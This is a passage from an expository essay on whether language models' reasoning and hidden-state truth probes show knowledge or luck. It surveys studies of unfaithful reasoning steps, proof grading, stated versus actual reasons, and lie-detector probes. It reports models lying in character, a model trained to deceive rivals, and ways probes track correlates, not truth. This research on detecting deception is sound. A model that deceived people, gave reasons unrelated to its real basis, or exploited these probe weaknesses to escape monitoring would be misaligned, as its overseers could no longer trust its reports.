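Most models now write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, so people can grade the steps. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) did this in *GRACE*, using questions that come with a text containing everything needed to answer them. Ten models wrote step-by-step solutions, and trained annotators checked 2,044 steps from 437 of these. They marked a step as unfaithful if the text neither stated nor implied it. Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 percent still reached the correct answer.

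That figure is a share of the flawed solutions, so it doesn't mean that half of all correct answers rested on false steps. Pham and colleagues also chose the 437 solutions for difficulty, picking ones on which automatic judges had disagreed, so flaws are probably more common among them than in ordinary use.

An unfaithful step can be true, because the annotators had to reject even a true statement if the model had brought it in from outside the text. And a false step may not matter to the conclusion, like Smith's mistake about Brown's car in Lehrer's office case. To count Gettier cases, annotators would also have to decide whether each rejected step was false and whether the answer would have lost its support without it.

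### Right answers with invalid mathematics

Reasoning is easier to grade in mathematics, because experts largely agree on what follows from what. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with a background in mathematical olympiads graded 5,062 solutions that six models had written to competition problems. On one group of 112 problems with definite final answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 percent of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30 percent when the judges required a valid proof as well as the right answer. The two models were therefore further apart in mathematical ability than their answers alone suggested.

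Some of the loss may come from mistakes by the judges. When two of them graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4 percent of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues assumed that each judge errs independently with probability p, so that

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives a p of about 5 percent. If the judges wrongly rejected 5 percent of valid proofs, that could explain more than half of Gemini's loss but only about a sixth of o3's.

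The drop can be much larger when the answer is easy to guess. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) asked models either to find the best possible bound in an inequality or to choose the correct relation between two expressions. Accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 percent when automatic judges also checked the steps, and OpenAI's o1 got fewer than 10 percent of the problems fully right.

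In an invented problem of the same type, a model is asked for the largest C such that a/b + b/a ≥ C for all positive numbers a and b. It might set a and b both to 1, get 2, and declare that this is the minimum. The answer is correct, but it rests on the false general rule that such expressions are smallest when the variables are equal. For a/b + 4b/a, the same rule gives 5, while the true minimum is 4, where a is twice b. The rule happens to work for the first problem, just as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 happens to give the correct answer, 1/4.

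Models have improved since then. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 382 competition problems and counted a solution only if it had the right final answer and a complete justification, a rule meant to exclude "incomplete or lucky solutions". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4 percent of the problems, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 8.1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore gave right answers with inadequate support on at most 6.6 percent of the problems. For Qwen3-8B the limit is nearly 92 percent, which is too high to show whether such answers were common.

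An automatic judge applied this rule, and automatic judges can be lenient. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had experts grade university-level proofs by five leading models of the time. In some subjects, such as analysis, many proofs were well organized and plausible but contained a few subtle, fatal gaps. The automatic judge Llama 4 Maverick gave an overall result of 90.2 percent, compared with the experts' 67.7 percent. The judge used by Petrov and colleagues did better, agreeing with a stronger model's careful assessment on 93.5 percent of 200 solutions.

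A rejected solution may also omit a step without containing a false one. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be as brief as possible, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.9 points, because models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. The same models had often justified their answers fully under the normal instructions. A model that leaves a gap in its solution may therefore have omitted something it could have supplied, rather than guessed.

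### Proofs that a computer checks

A computer checks every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so the written argument in an accepted proof has no false steps. This check also doesn't depend on human judges, who sometimes overlook errors, as the olympiad judges did.

A strict proof check covers more than the individual steps. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems for AI systems, rejects any file that uses Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It allows only three standard axioms, so a model can't assume what it is supposed to prove. It also compares the theorem in the file with a reference version, because a model could correctly prove a slightly different statement. A second, independent program then repeats the check. For yes-or-no questions, *OpenFrontiers* does not report how often a model gives the right answer without a proof, since guessing would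 score 50 percent.

Someone who relies on a proof that has passed such a check isn't in Smith's position, because no part of the argument is false. But the check covers only the finished text, not the model's hidden states. A model could guess every line, trying alternatives whenever Lean rejected one, and the finished proof would support the theorem just as well. So the proof alone doesn't show whether the model itself knew that the theorem was true.

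### Success with the wrong explanation

Camilo Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* tests whether a model's explanations are right when its actions succeed. The model, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, had to improve a computer system over ten rounds. In each round it looked at measurements, proposed a cause for the system's performance, made a change and saw the result. An action counted as successful if performance improved, and an explanation did if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted.

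| Task | Actions that succeeded | Explanations that succeeded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs run faster by changing how a compiler translates them | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Improving the training settings of an image-recognition network | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

For one program, the model proposed reducing cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.27 percent faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2 percent. In the other task, the model correctly attributed unstable training to a change of training method, but its remedy failed, and the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

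Chacón Sartori compares the compiler results to Gettier cases and calls them epistemic luck, because the model succeeded but incorrectly explained how. The table gives separate rates for actions and explanations, so it doesn't show exactly how often this happened, but between 31 and 59 of every 100 compiler rounds must have combined a successful action with a failed explanation. In the training task, at most 10 of every 100 rounds could have done so.

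The samples are small. The compiler task used ten programs, and the training task used a single small network for ten rounds, so the −30 points amounts to three rounds. The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 33 to 91 points for the 61-point gap between the tasks, but this interval can't show how a different network would have behaved. In a further experiment that varied how many past rounds the model could see, the average success rate on the compiler task never exceeded 33 percent, less than half the 72 percent in the main result.

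The scoring is also uneven between the tasks. Explanations of unstable training concern quantities the model can see directly, such as the size of the error, while the compiler measurements are only rough indicators of what happens inside a processor. A correct explanation may therefore fail because the right thing wasn't measured, and a wrong one may succeed because the measurement changed for another reason. Chacón Sartori acknowledges both problems and puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points, but argues that it can't account for the reversal. The 72 percent score for actions also needs to be compared with the score for random changes, because it would not be impressive if those also made programs slightly faster most of the time.

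Even if the figures are accurate, a wrong explanation doesn't make a success lucky. Doctors prescribed aspirin successfully for decades before anyone understood how it works. Chacón Sartori suggests that the compiler changes worked because the model had learned sound rules of thumb from its training text. If so, the successes came from a fairly reliable method, and Sosa might count them as apt, since his archer doesn't have to be able to explain the shot either.

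The comparison with Gettier also conflicts with another of the paper's claims. Chacón Sartori argues that the model does not base its actions on its explanations in the way a person bases a belief on evidence. But Smith's false belief about Jones matters because he bases his conclusion on it. If the model didn't act on its false claim about cache misses, the claim only accompanied the action and wasn't a lemma behind it. If the model did act on the claim, the case is much closer to Gettier's, but then the model does sometimes base its actions on its explanations. To decide between these possibilities, an experimenter would have to change the explanation and see whether the action changed.

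### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

The same doubt applies to every study that grades written steps. Pham and colleagues distinguish between reasoning that the given text supports and reasoning that reflects how the model actually reached its decision. A solution can have either property without the other. A model might write that Beethoven was born in Austria but answer "the euro" because it associates him with Germany, or it might write a perfect argument for an answer it had guessed.

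Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' stated reasons with reasons inferred from their choices. Models had to choose between two options, such as two drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. From 400 problems on each topic, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute:

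log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute, each β is that attribute's weight, and β₀ covers any general preference for A. The inferred reason is the attribute whose term βd most favours the predicted choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and adherence 0.4, and drug B is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on adherence. Efficacy then contributes 1.5 towards B and adherence 0.8. If a model chose B and named adherence as its reason, that reason would not match the inferred one.

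Across four families of mostly small models, these weights predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems, but the models' stated reason matched the one inferred from the weights only 61.0 percent of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes had nearly equal influence. In a related comparison, the two reasons differed in 42 percent of such cases and in 11 percent of cases where one attribute clearly had more influence.

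The weights are only estimates, so the inferred reason could be wrong. To check this, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed and removed one attribute at a time from the problem. Removing the inferred reason changed the model's choice in 59.2 percent of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0 percent. The stated reasons were therefore a worse guide to what the choice depended on, though they still had some influence. The choices were artificial and had no right answer, and the models gave only one-word reasons, so the results are weaker evidence about long mathematical solutions, where later steps build on earlier ones.

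Whether a model needs its written steps depends partly on how much it can work out without them. Gemini 3 Pro could answer many two-step questions immediately, so a false step in its written answer might have had no effect. Models that had to answer four-step questions immediately scored near chance, so if a model gets such questions right when it can write first, the writing must be helping.

But written reasoning could help partly for reasons unrelated to its content. In the same experiments, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions from 46 to 60 percent. The numbers carried no information about the question, but they gave the model more tokens over which to compute. A tester therefore has to find out whether the answer depends on the content of the steps.

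One way to test whether a model relied on a false step is to edit that step and let the model continue. If replacing "Beethoven was born in Austria" with "Beethoven was born in Japan" changes the answer from "the euro" to "the yen", the model was using that line. The original "Austria" was then probably a false lemma, and the model reached the correct answer by accident. If the answer stays "the euro", the model may have reached it another way, or it may have disregarded the edited line because the error was obvious. Replacing Austria with Switzerland would be a better test, because the error is less obvious and the currency is still different.

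## Evidence from probes: truth and the features that accompany it

A model's written reasons may differ from what produced its answer, so researchers have also looked for signs of knowledge in the hidden states. Even if a probe can separate true statements from false ones there, the model may not represent which are true, because other features correlate with truth in ordinary data. For example, true statements tend to be more familiar than false ones. A probe that relies on such a feature can score nearly as well as one that detects truth.

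### How to build a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made an early set of 6,084 labelled statements for this purpose. The statements cover six topics, including cities, animals and companies, and most were made from tables of facts. For example, the row for hydrogen gave the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row gave the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

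To train a logistic probe, σ(w · h + b), on the hidden states h of such statements, a researcher adjusts w and b to make the average penalty as small as possible, where the penalty is

−log(score) for a true statement, and −log(1 − score) for a false one

With natural logarithms, a true statement that scores 0.9 costs 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 costs 2.30.

Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network in place of the logistic formula. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. Its average accuracy was 71 percent with Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83 percent with Llama 2 7B. The same kind of network reached only 54 percent when they trained it on BERT's hidden states, so the wording of the sentences probably revealed little about whether they were true.

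They suggested that a model might "know" that a statement it has just produced is false. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked more closely at cases where a probe and a model's own answer disagree. On one set of science questions, a probe on the open model GPT-J was right 88.6 percent of the time, and the model's answers were right 84.1 percent of the time. But most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was uncertain, and only one of the three question sets had many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. The probe also had an advantage from training on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than a probe's on two of the three sets.

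### A probe that reads only familiarity

Testing a probe on a new topic doesn't rule out that it detects something else that accompanies truth in every topic. Hardly anyone has written the false sentences made by swapping values between rows of a table, but the model's training text probably contained many of the true ones in some form. Familiarity could therefore have helped Azaria and Mitchell's probe on all six topics.

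Suppose that 90 percent of the true statements in a test and 10 percent of the false ones are familiar to the model. A hypothetical probe scores familiar statements 1 and all others 0, regardless of their truth. AUROC is the share of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

| True statement | False statement | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
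| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | True one scores higher |
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Tie |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | Tie |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | False one scores higher |

The AUROC is 0.81 + ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.90. In general, if a share a of the true statements and a share b of the false ones are familiar,

AUROC = (1 + a − b)/2

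Now suppose the test consists mostly of obscure truths and popular misconceptions, so that 10 percent of the true statements and 90 percent of the false ones are familiar. The same probe scores 0.10. A probe that detected truth would score 1 on both tests, but someone who ran only the ordinary test would see the first probe score 0.90 and might attribute the missing 0.10 to noise.

A probe can also respond to both features. Suppose it adds 2 points for familiarity and 1 for truth. It then misranks a true and a false statement only when the true one is unfamiliar (1 point) and the false one is familiar (2 points). Such pairs make up 1 percent of the ordinary test and 81 percent of the reversed one, so the AUROC is 0.99 on the first and 0.19 on the second. A score far below chance on a reversed test therefore shows that a correlate outweighs truth in the probe, but the probe may still respond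 to truth as well.

### Control tasks and what they miss

A probe may also succeed by memorizing its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes read the grammatical category of each word, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "cat" might always belong to category 17. These assignments have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined

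selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task. But the neural network also learned the random categories almost perfectly, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

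High selectivity doesn't show that a probe has found truth, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes it as a sign that a model genuinely encodes the property in question. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. The obvious way is to label statements true or false at random. Memorizing those labels would not help with new statements, so every probe would score about 50 percent on the control. The familiarity probe would get about 90 percent of the real labels right, which gives it a high selectivity of 40 points. That score would come from a feature that is present in the hidden states but isn't truth, rather than from memorization.

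*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows the same problem with artificial data. A probe had to detect a concept that was absent from a model's hidden states. Its accuracy was about 50 percent when the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, but rose as the two became more correlated in the data, because the probe could use the hidden states' information about the main task.

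### Labels that record what people believe

Even if familiarity plays no role, people supply the labels for a truth probe, and they label as true what they believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes where this could lead, using a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show. People train an additional component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple situations in which they are sure of the answer.

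At least two kinds of reporter would give the right answer every time in training. A "direct translator" uses the model's internal state to work out where the diamond is, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief later replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. Christiano and colleagues argue that it isn't obvious which of the two training would produce.

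Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator. If someone labelled "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, a probe that read common opinion would fit the labels better than one that read truth. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the model's internal state, but a human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that the video leaves open.

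This argument doesn't show how often a real probe reads human opinion. A linear probe is too simple to compute what a person would conclude from a video. But a language model is trained to predict what people write, so its hidden states may already represent common opinion, and the probe would only have to read it.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe gave a probability of truth to each text, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". They fitted it by making the following penalty small:

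penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is right. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth is consistent in this way and that few other features of a language model are likely to be. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, their method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but their method's did not.

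Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can meet the consistency requirement. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the others. Its penalty would be zero, the lowest possible.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the fitting process will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tried the method on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. They ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many of the probes separated the prompts by that word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

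They also ran a more realistic version in which the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. However, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which gave the model a reason to agree with her. When the prompt only implied her opinion, nearly half of the probes still predicted it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) could not reproduce this last result with another model, Mistral-7B, where most probes stayed accurate.

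Labels would have prevented the confusion with "Banana", because the random words were unrelated to the reviews. But labels don't help with a feature that correlates with them, such as familiarity.

### Characters who deny the facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines what existing truth and lie detectors measure. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies well-known facts, for a total of 8,916 responses. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

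Von Klinski and colleagues counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition because a user would read the same falsehood whether or not the model was playing a role, though an actor who speaks a false line isn't normally lying. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly as an assistant.

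A probe could get a perfect score on this form of the test without detecting truth, by recognizing the instruction "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", which comes only before false answers. In a harder version, both the true and the false answer follow the instruction. In one text the conspiracy theorist says the Moon landing was real, and in the other he says the government faked it.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All were linear, and they differed mainly in their training data:

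- The "opposed instructions" probe, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, learned from true scientific statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. It had no false statements to learn from.
- The Did-You-Lie probe comes from *Did you lie?* (2026) by Cooney, Africa and Irving. A model says which country a city is in, honestly or not, and then answers whether it lied. The probe reads the hidden state at that second answer. Some of the training examples have the model lie and then deny it, so the word "no" isn't enough to show honesty.
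- The DolusChat probe learned from truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt.
- The "stated facts" probe learned from true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, which the researchers presented as the model's replies.
- The "self-description" probe compares only the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

The table gives AUROCs on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for these probes and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues built. The last three columns come from separate tests of possible correlates.

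| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Stated facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
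| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With separate prompts, the first four probes perform similarly. Under the shared prompt, the first two fall below chance, while the DolusChat and stated-facts probes hardly change. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the helpful-assistant instruction, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.991, so moving an answer to a prompt that did not produce it isn't enough to explain the drop.

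### Likelihood, belief and compliance

A confounder set is test data in which a specific feature that usually accompanies truth no longer does. Von Klinski and colleagues built three such sets, each with the feature opposed to truth.

The likelihood set uses the fact that models usually assign true answers a higher probability than false ones. In the original responses, the true answer was the more probable one in 83.1 percent of pairs, so a rule that always picked the more probable answer would have done fairly well. To reverse this, the prompt contains a quiz that awards points for false answers, including many rounds in which the model gives them. By the last question, such as whether 11 is a prime number, the model assigns the false answer the higher probability in every pair in the set.

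In the belief set, the model plays a character with a private false belief. For example, Nora thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the instructions let the model agree or disagree with her. A probe that detects agreement with the character will rank 13 above 42.

The compliance set sets truth against following instructions. The model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, and the false answer, "[11]", has the right ones.

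Compliance caused the most trouble. On Llama, every earlier probe except self-description scored below 0.4, so they mostly ranked false answers in the right format above true answers in the wrong one. The self-description probe scored 0.956, but this is hardly a success, because it ranked false answers above true ones almost always with separate prompts and always on the belief set.

A plausible explanation is that developers train models both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a lie and a formatting error both register as violations. Many probes also learned from data in which an instruction to be honest or dishonest accompanied the label. But the formatting test poorly predicts how a probe handles the characters. DolusChat had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, yet scored 0.901 under the shared prompt, where a true answer also goes against the instruction. Ignoring a rule about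 brackets and stepping out of character may be different features inside the model.

### When truth is readable but the probe ranks it backwards

These low scores don't mean that the models had lost track of the right answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes this point with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1. The model should report the digit to an ally and the other digit to a rival. With an ally, the true digit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a researcher who fits a probe only on conversations with allies can't tell from the labels which of the two it detects.

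With a rival, the two are always opposite. A ranking that puts the true digits in order therefore puts the prescribed answers in reverse order, and

AUROC for the true digit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu rewarded Google's Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it always did so. A probe fitted on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 for the true digit in conversations with rivals, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. But a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the 0.006 does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

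The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the better probe had about twice as many training examples. Also, the prompt states the digit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The result shows that the probe could still read the digit, but not that the model believed it.

A probe's perfect accuracy on allies didn't predict how it would perform on rivals either. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes fitted on different versions of the prompt. Both classified every new conversation with an ally correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

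### Training against the correlates

If truth and a correlate always agree in the training data, the natural remedy is to add examples in which they don't. To train their new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer to the stated-facts data. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled true. The true answer disobeys the instruction, and the model assigns the false one more than 99 percent of the probability, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood in these questions.

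Most of the improvement seems to come from this addition. Using the same two topics as the stated-facts probe, the new probe raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975 under the shared character prompt and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance set. The training was designed to produce the perfect compliance score, so the result with the characters is more informative, because the training data contained no characters. On Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988 under the shared prompt. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 with the wizard from Harry Potter's world, who answers questions such as whether a winged horse is a living animal.

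*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* uses another remedy. The researchers add the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer, and the probe has to detect whether that word fits the answer. They balance the examples so that nothing about the answer alone predicts the label. This helped on new sets of questions in five of six comparisons. But a probe could still rely on a correlate of correctness by combining it with the added word. If 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones are familiar, a probe could be right 90 percent of the time by accepting "True" after familiar answers and "False" after unfamiliar ones.

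A larger difficulty is that researchers can only test whether a probe separates truth from the correlates they have thought of. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three confounder tests, scoring 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for the character's belief and 0.990 for compliance. It also scored 1.000 with separate prompts, but 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more correlates to find.

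One candidate is the model's judgement of its own answer while it is in character. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist has just affirmed that the Moon landing was real, it may answer "Did you lie?" as the theorist would. The belief set might miss this, because it only describes what Nora thinks and doesn't ask the model to speak for her. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) provides some support from a different setting, where probes trained on correctness often followed the model's own judgement when the two conflicted. Nobody has tested whether this explains the 0.171.

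The confounder tests can also underestimate a probe. A probe that compares only the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on the character's belief with Gemma 4, but 0.916 under the shared prompt. The three tests identify particular weaknesses but don't predict how well a probe will perform when many features change together.

### Confounder sets and sensitivity

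A confounder set is an approximate test of a probe's sensitivity, meaning whether the probe would still have classified a statement as true if the statement had been false. Ordinary test data can't show this, because its false statements are usually also less familiar and less probable than its true ones. A confounder set includes false statements that are as familiar or probable as true statements usually are.

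The compliance set is a stricter test than sensitivity requires. The closest false alternative to "[13]" is "[11]", which differs only in the sum. The compliance set instead compares "[11]" with "(13)", so a probe passes only if it gives truth more weight than format. A probe that adds 2 points for the right format and 1 for truth would rank "[13]" above "[11]" but would also rank "[11]" above "(13)", and so get every pair in the set wrong. Researchers could measure both sensitivity to truth and whether truth outweighs format by including all four combinations of true or false sums and right or wrong brackets.

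Passing the test also makes the researcher's opinion of the probe more sensitive, but only to the correlate in the test set. Similarly, Goldman's Sam may be able to tell Judy from her twin and still be fooled by another lookalike. For the Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma 4, three correlates were ruled out and at least one remained.

The accidents discussed so far are in the test. The character experiments can't detect an accident in the model, because von Klinski and colleagues removed the questions that a model answers wrongly as an assistant. That was reasonable for testing whether probes recover what a model believes when it plays a part. But the same filter, applied to the model that names each country's most mentioned city, would remove Australia, Brazil and Turkey. In the seven remaining countries the most mentioned city is the capital, so a probe that read only the model's mark for the most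 mentioned city would give the same results as a probe for capitals.

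## Evidence from transfer: probes on negations, new subjects and new tasks

A confounder set tests a probe against one specific correlate. Researchers who don't know which correlate to suspect can instead fit a probe on one set of statements and test it on different material, such as negated sentences, a new subject or a different task. A probe that relied on something peculiar to the original statements should fail this test, so success makes it less likely that its earlier readings were correct by luck.

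Testing a probe on new statements resembles applying the safety condition for methods, with the probe as the method and the new statements as the nearby cases. But researchers usually choose the new statements because data are available, not because they are near. A probe that fails on arithmetic may still be safe for geography, just as barn façades in Sweden may not affect whether Henry knows he sees a barn. Safety also allows almost no errors, whereas some researchers count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer. And a probe that tracks a correlate of truth, such as likelihood, can transfer to new subjects if the correlate accompanies truth in most subjects.

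### Statements with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, adding 10,000 statements about capitals to the training data. They negated some of the statements about science and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50 percent. The ranges below cover three layers.

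| Test statements | Negations in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain science | None | 81–83% |
| Negated science | None | 37–41% |
| Negated science | Companies | 53–60% |
| Plain companies | None | 72–77% |
| Negated companies | None | 43–56% |
| Negated companies | Science | 57–63% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, their shorter online version, lists candidates such as "true and contains no negation". A probe that detected exactly this feature would call every negated statement false and score 50 percent. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the plain one, and would score about 18 percent on science. The actual scores of 37 to 41 percent lie between these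 figures, so neither explanation accounts for them by itself.

Adding negations to the training data helped only a little. The 550 negated statements about companies made up about 3 percent of that data, so a probe could have fit them poorly and still had a low average loss. The result therefore doesn't rule out a probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements.

Burns and colleagues' method, which uses no labels, did no better. Its accuracy on pairs of plain and negated statements was 50 to 57 percent, and 50 is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers, the neural-network probes had a low penalty because they detected which statement contained the negation.

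All three layers were among the last nine of the model's 60. Readers of the online version objected that middle layers would have been better, and one reported that the best probe for Llama 3.3 70B was at layer 22 of 80.

### Where in the model the reversal happens

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares probes fitted at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. They nearly always ranked false negations, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", above true ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, the probes ranked both plain and negated statements correctly.

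The explanation uses two directions that *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) had proposed. One separates true from false in the same way for all statements, and the other does so in opposite ways for plain and negated ones. In simplified form,

score = g·t + p·t·s

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, s is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and g and p are the strengths of the two directions in the probe. The score is (g + p)t for plain statements and (g − p)t for negated ones. If p is larger than g, the probe ranks plain statements correctly and negated ones in reverse.

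In training data without negations, s is always 1, so t and t·s are identical and the labels can't distinguish them. A probe will then tend to use whichever direction is stronger at its layer. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant.

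This doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, because those probes used late layers, where the general direction should have been strong. Their model was also older, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that transfer to negations depends on the model. They fitted probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six subjects with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B.

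Bao and colleagues concluded that the inconsistency lies in weaker models rather than in the probes. But they probed the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, where the two directions are about equally strong. A later layer might have given six successes instead of four, so part of the apparent effect of capability could come from the choice of layer.

### Conflicting results on new tasks

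In June 2025, Bao and colleagues reported that truth probes transfer well to new tasks, while Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues reported in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that they mostly don't.

| | Bao and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
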